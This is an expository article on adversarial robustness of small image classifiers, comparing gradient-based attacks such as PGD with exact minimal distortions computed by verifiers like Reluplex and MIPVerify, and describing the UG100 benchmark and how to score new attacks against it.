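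On the ordinary network in L∞, Reluplex mostly finished the searches where an adversarial example was close. The attack's distances averaged 0.042 in the searches that finished and about 0.078 in the 52 that timed out. In those 52, Reluplex had lowered the attack's distance by only about 2% on average before time ran out. The 6.0% reduction for all 90 searches is therefore a lower bound, since any further progress could only have raised it.

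### Why the attack stopped short

The gap averaged 6% to 12%, but in many cases the closest adversarial example was 30% or 40% nearer than the one the attack found. The attack's distortion in those cases was 43% to 67% above the minimum, on a network with only 72 ReLUs.

Carlini and colleagues attribute the attack's misses to local minima and support this with a test. When they moved the starting point a small step towards the known closest example and ran gradient descent again, it reached that example much more often. The attack could therefore find the closest example but had gone in the wrong direction at the start. An attacker can't use this method without already knowing the closest example.

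When the attack did badly on an image for one target digit, it tended to do badly for many of the others. For one image of a 9 on the adversarially trained network, the exact L∞ distances were 21% to 47% smaller than those the attack found. In the most extreme cases, gradient descent initially moved away from the closest adversarial example for most of the targets.

A common untargeted attack runs nine targeted attacks and keeps the nearest result. Because the targeted attacks' failures are correlated, this is less likely to avoid a bad local minimum than nine independent attempts would be. Starting the same attack from several different points is probably a better use of the extra computation.

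### One defence measured against the true distance

Exact distances can also show whether a defence works. Carlini and colleagues compared the two networks in L∞ on the 35 cases where both searches finished.

| | Ordinary | Adversarially trained | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack's mean distance | 0.042 | 0.18 | 4.3 |
| Exact mean distance | 0.039 | 0.165 | 4.2 |

They report this as an improvement of 423%. The second distance is 4.23 times the first, so the increase is 323%.

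The 35 cases are a biased sample because they include only those that Reluplex could finish on the ordinary network, where the distances tend to be small. The published averages show that the defence still helps across all 90 cases. On the ordinary network, the reported distances average 0.061, and each is an upper bound, so the true average is no higher. On the adversarially trained network, the 81 finished searches average 0.193. Even if the other nine distances were zero, the average over 90 would be about 0.173. The defence therefore increased the mean distance at least 2.8-fold on these ten images.

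Adversarial training did not help in 7 of the 35 cases, where the closest adversarial example was on average 12.8% nearer to the input than on the original network. The 35 cases come from at most ten images, so the 7 failures may involve only one or two images.

In the table, adversarial training increased the attack's distances and the exact ones by about the same factor. If the network had learned to resist only the attack it trained on, a common worry about adversarial training, the attack's distances might have grown much more than the exact ones. The attack in the table is different from the one used for training, which makes the test stronger, but Carlini and colleagues tried only one defence on one small architecture.

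Reluplex finished far more searches on the adversarially trained network. This puzzled Carlini and colleagues, because that network's adversarial examples were farther from the original images, which meant a larger ball to search. They guessed that the network used its ReLUs less, so they counted the ReLUs that switched between each image and its adversarial example, but found no statistically significant difference between the networks. This count compares only two points, however, and misses ReLUs that switch elsewhere in the ball. Tjeng and colleagues later found that three different kinds of robust training all left a significant fraction of ReLUs provably stable within the tested radius, which may explain why Reluplex finished more searches.

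### Misses near the allowed radius

Many robustness tests fix a radius around an input and use an attack to search for any adversarial example within it. The usual attack is projected gradient descent (PGD), which here starts from a random point in the ball. Tjeng and colleagues describe its success in terms of basins of attraction. The basin of an adversarial example is the set of starting points from which PGD reaches it, so the chance of success from one random start is the fraction of the ball that these basins cover.

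This share is easy to calculate for the two-input network. In the L∞ ball of radius 0.8, the starting point can fall in one of three zones:

- **x1 + x2 above 0.5 (24% of the ball):** h1 is on, and the search climbs to (0.8, 0.8), where score B is 1.1. The attack succeeds.
- **x1 below −1/3 (29%):** h2 is on, and the search moves left until x1 = −0.8, where score B is only 0.7. The attack fails.
- **Everywhere else (47%):** score B is flat, so the search never moves.

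At radius 0.75, which is exactly ε*, 22% of starts succeed, and at 0.9 only 26% do. At radius 1 the share rises to 61%, because the whole left edge, including (−1, 0), is now in class B, so starts in the second zone succeed as well. Repeating the attack helps, but at radius 0.8 ten random starts would still all fail about 7% of the time.

Tjeng and colleagues looked for the same pattern in real digit classifiers. They used four networks with the same 4,804-ReLU architecture, each with certified training for a different L∞ radius from 0.1 to 0.4. They grouped the vulnerable test images by exact distance ε* into bins 0.01 wide and recorded how often PGD succeeded from a single random start. PGD was very successful when ε* was small, but its success rate fell sharply as ε* approached the allowed radius. At the same ε*, PGD also did worse on a network trained for a larger radius, as long as ε*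 was well below both networks' training radii.

The table gives their main results for the same four networks. It lists the share of test digits that each network misclassifies without any change, the share for which PGD finds an error within the radius, and the exact share for which an error exists, from MIPVerify. The last column is the fraction of correctly classified but vulnerable images that PGD missed.

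| Radius | Wrong without any change | Wrong under PGD | Exact | Missed by PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.89% | 4.11% | 4.38% | 11% |
| 0.2 | 4.23% | 9.54% | 10.68% | 18% |
| 0.3 | 11.40% | 22.70% | 25.79% | 21% |
| 0.4 | 26.13% | 39.22% | 48.98% | 43% |

At radius 0.4, PGD missed 976 of the 10,000 test images. MIPVerify found an adversarial example for every image on which PGD succeeded.

Tjeng and colleagues point out that someone could exploit this weakness by training a network so that its closest adversarial examples lie just inside the standard test radius. The network would look robust under PGD but still be vulnerable at that radius.

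### Eighteen networks with exact distances

In 2023 Marro and Lombardi knew of only one earlier study like theirs, by Carlini and colleagues, which had 90 cases per network and norm. Their comparison, UG100, uses the exact L∞ distances described in the section on costs. Each dataset has nine networks, made by training three architectures in three ways: normally, on adversarial examples, and with the penalty on unstable ReLUs. The last three columns give the share of images for which MIPVerify proved its distance optimal.

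| Architecture | ReLUs | Parameters | Ordinary | Adversarial | Unstable-ReLU penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits A | 100 | 79,510 | 95.4% | 99.6% | 82.5% |
| Digits B | 256 | 2,674 | 74.6% | 85.7% | 75.6% |
| Digits C | 288 | 3,098 | 86.2% | 97.3% | 95.6% |
| CIFAR-10 A | 1,800 | 18,234 | 81.2% | 82.5% | 92.7% |
| CIFAR-10 B | 980 | 11,330 | 56.3% | 58.9% | 81.7% |
| CIFAR-10 C | 464 | 1,922 | 100% | 100% | 100% |

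All but the last architecture have a single hidden layer. Each image went through the same steps:

1. Seven attacks searched for an adversarial example, and the nearest one gave an upper bound on ε*.
2. MIPVerify, with Gurobi as its solver, searched a box 1.05 times as large as that bound, for up to 120 seconds. The extra 5% allows for numerical differences between the attacks and the solver. If MIPVerify found no solution, it tried again with factors of 1.25, 1.5 and 2.
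3. If it had found a solution but not proved it optimal, a second run had 7,200 seconds.

Each run used one processor thread and stopped when the upper and lower bounds were within 0.00001 of each other, a hundred times finer than the precision of the 2017 searches. Marro and Lombardi removed every image on which MIPVerify crashed for at least one network, and left unfinished cases out of their comparison with the attacks.

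### Seven attacks and their excess distances

Two of the seven attacks, PGD and Carlini and Wagner's, appeared earlier. A third adds random noise to the image. The fast gradient sign method takes one step along the sign of the gradient, and the basic iterative method takes many small ones. DeepFool treats the network as linear, steps to the nearest decision boundary of that linear version, and repeats. Brendel and Bethge's attack starts from a point that is already misclassified and follows the decision boundary towards the original image.

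Four of the attacks (PGD, noise, the fast gradient sign method and the basic iterative method) need a radius in advance. For these, Marro and Lombardi shrank the radius step by step and then bisected.

The table gives each attack's mean excess distance, averaged over the nine networks for each dataset. The attacks used thorough settings, with up to 5,000 iterations.

| Attack | Digits | CIFAR-10 |
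|---|---|---|
| Basic iterative method | 10.9% | 20.0% |
| PGD | 11.0% | 19.4% |
| Carlini and Wagner | 17.5% | 10.7% |
| Brendel and Bethge | 18.5% | 508.7% |
| DeepFool | 21.6% | 6.1% |
| Fast gradient sign method | 44.4% | 31.8% |
| Random noise | 414.5% | 1,206.8% |
| Nearest result of all seven | 4.1% | 2.2% |

No attack was best on both datasets. DeepFool came closest to the minimal distortion on the photographs but ranked only fifth on the digits. The basic iterative method failed to find any adversarial example for 8% of the photographs, and its 20.0% figure presumably excludes them.

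Taking the nearest result from several attacks removes much of the error. On the digits, PGD combined with Carlini and Wagner's attack had a mean excess of 8.0% over the exact distance. Adding Brendel and Bethge's attack reduced this to 4.7%, although that attack was worse on its own than either of the other two. Its results were within 1/255 of the exact distance for 58.8% of the digits, more than for any other attack, so its high mean must come from a minority of bad failures. Those failures do not affect the combined result, because another attack supplies the nearest example. Adding the fast gradient sign method and random noise gave no measurable improvement.

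Marro and Lombardi also tried faster settings, with 200 iterations or fewer for most attacks. All seven attacks then took about eight hours on one desktop computer with a mid-range graphics card. The pool's excess was 4.65% on the digits and 2.04% on the photographs, the latter slightly lower than with the thorough settings. Part of the reason may be Brendel and Bethge's attack, whose excess on the photographs fell from 508.7% to 50.6%. Its steps were a hundred times larger with the faster settings, so with the thorough settings it probably got stuck near its distant starting points.

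### Predicting the exact distance from the attack's

An attack that overshoots can still be useful if the error is predictable. If an attack always returned a distance 10% too large, dividing by 1.1 would give ε* exactly. Marro and Lombardi fitted a straight line relating the exact distance to the pool's distance. They measured the fit with R², which is 1 when every point lies on the line and 0 when the line predicts no better than the mean. Over nine networks, R² averaged 0.992 on the digits and 0.997 on the photographs with the thorough settings, and 0.990 and 0.998 with the settings that used less compute.

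The averages include some weaker cases. On Digits C with adversarial training, R² was 0.981 and the pool's excess was 8.8%, the highest of any network. With the low-compute settings, the figures were 0.977 and 9.5%. The lowest excess was 0.26%, on CIFAR-10 A with the penalty on unstable ReLUs.

Underestimating ε* is safer than overestimating it, so Marro and Lombardi also fitted a cautious line, meant to be too high for only 1% of images. With the thorough settings, the line was too high for 0.9% to 1.2% of held-out images, depending on the network. With the less thorough settings, it was too high for 4.1% on one network.

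Such a line gives a quick estimate of how small ε* might be, but no proof. Fitting it requires exact distances for the same network, so it saves work only on further images and doesn't help with a network that is too large to verify. The 1% also applies to ordinary test images, and someone who chooses the image can look for one on which the attacks do unusually badly.

### Scoring a new attack

*UG100 Dataset* (Marro and Lombardi, 2022) is a 2.5 GB collection of the results of all seven attacks and MIPVerify's bounds and solving times. It was still online in November 2025 on Zenodo, a public research archive. *UG100* (Marro and Lombardi, 2022) is a small Python package for using the dataset, and the main Python package index still listed the package in June 2026. Carlini and colleagues wrote that they also intended to publish their data, but no release seems to have followed. The distances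 that Elsaleh and colleagues' verifier found for 185 digits could serve the same purpose as *UG100 Dataset* for a somewhat different kind of network.

UG100 identifies each image by its position in the test set and doesn't include the images themselves, so the user has to download MNIST and CIFAR-10 separately. The networks come with the code for the 2023 paper. Scoring an attack then goes like this:

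1. Run the attack, untargeted and in L∞, on the same images and the same trained networks.
2. Check that every result has valid pixel values and really changes the class, then measure its distance again.
3. Where MIPVerify finished, divide the attack's distance by the exact one and subtract 1.
4. Where it didn't, use its two bounds to get a range for the excess.
5. Count the images on which the attack found nothing, and report them separately.

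For step 4, suppose the attack's distance is 0.06 and MIPVerify proved only that ε* lies between 0.04 and 0.05. The excess is then between 20% and 50%. If the attack had instead found an example at distance 0.045, that example would be closer than the solver's best, and the excess would be between 0% and 12.5%.

Step 5 keeps failures on hard images from making an attack look better than it is. An attack that fails on the hardest tenth of images may well have a lower mean excess than one that finds a distant adversarial example for each of them.

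An attack's distance should never be below ε* by more than the solver's tolerance. If it is, the cause may be an invalid pixel, a different version of the network, a different tie rule or a numerical error in the verifier. A verifier error could also affect results unrelated to the attack. Marro and Lombardi's plots contain no point below this limit.

Anyone tuning an attack should also use separate images for tuning and evaluation. Marro and Lombardi tuned theirs on the first 250 test images of each dataset and excluded those images from the results.

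Finally, anyone reporting the score should specify which average it uses. Marro and Lombardi appear to compare mean distances and give the difference as a percentage of the exact mean. Carlini and colleagues calculate a percentage for each search, relative to the attack's distance, and average those. They also used targeted attacks, whereas an untargeted attack can miss the nearest example of most classes and still find the nearest one overall. The difference between 11.6% in 2017 and 4.1% in 2023 therefore doesn't show that attacks improved.

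### What a small mean excess hides

Suppose an attack finds the exact distance for 99 images out of 100 and overshoots by 40% on the last. Its mean excess is 0.4%. If the exact distances are spread evenly between 0.01 and 0.1, and the bad result is equally likely for any image, R² is about 0.991. Both numbers look excellent, even though one image in a hundred is far more fragile than the attack's result suggests. Reporting the median, the 99th percentile and the worst case for each network would show this.

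The mean is also a poor guide to how many images an attack will misjudge at a fixed radius. If an attack overshoots by exactly 4% on every image, then at radius 0.1 it misses the images whose ε* lies between about 0.096 and 0.1. These could be almost none of the images or a large share, depending on how the distances are distributed. Tjeng and colleagues' warning about training describes the case where the distances cluster just below the radius.

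A threshold of 1/255, the smallest step in an 8-bit image, can be misleading too. The pool came within that distance of ε* for 98.4% of photographs but only 79.8% of digits. The excess was also lower for photographs, but 1/255 is not a small gap for them. Marro and Lombardi's adversarial training on CIFAR-10 used a radius of 2/255, so an attack could overshoot ε* by half that radius and still meet the threshold.

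The unfinished cases may also make the attacks look better than they are. When every attack finds a distortion far above the minimum, MIPVerify must search a larger box and is more likely to run out of time. The comparison may therefore be more likely to leave out the images on which the attacks did worst. On CIFAR-10 B with ordinary training, 43.7% of the images were unfinished, so the reported excess of 1.4% describes only a little over half of the images. UG100 includes bounds for the unfinished cases, which readers can use to check how much larger the excess could be.
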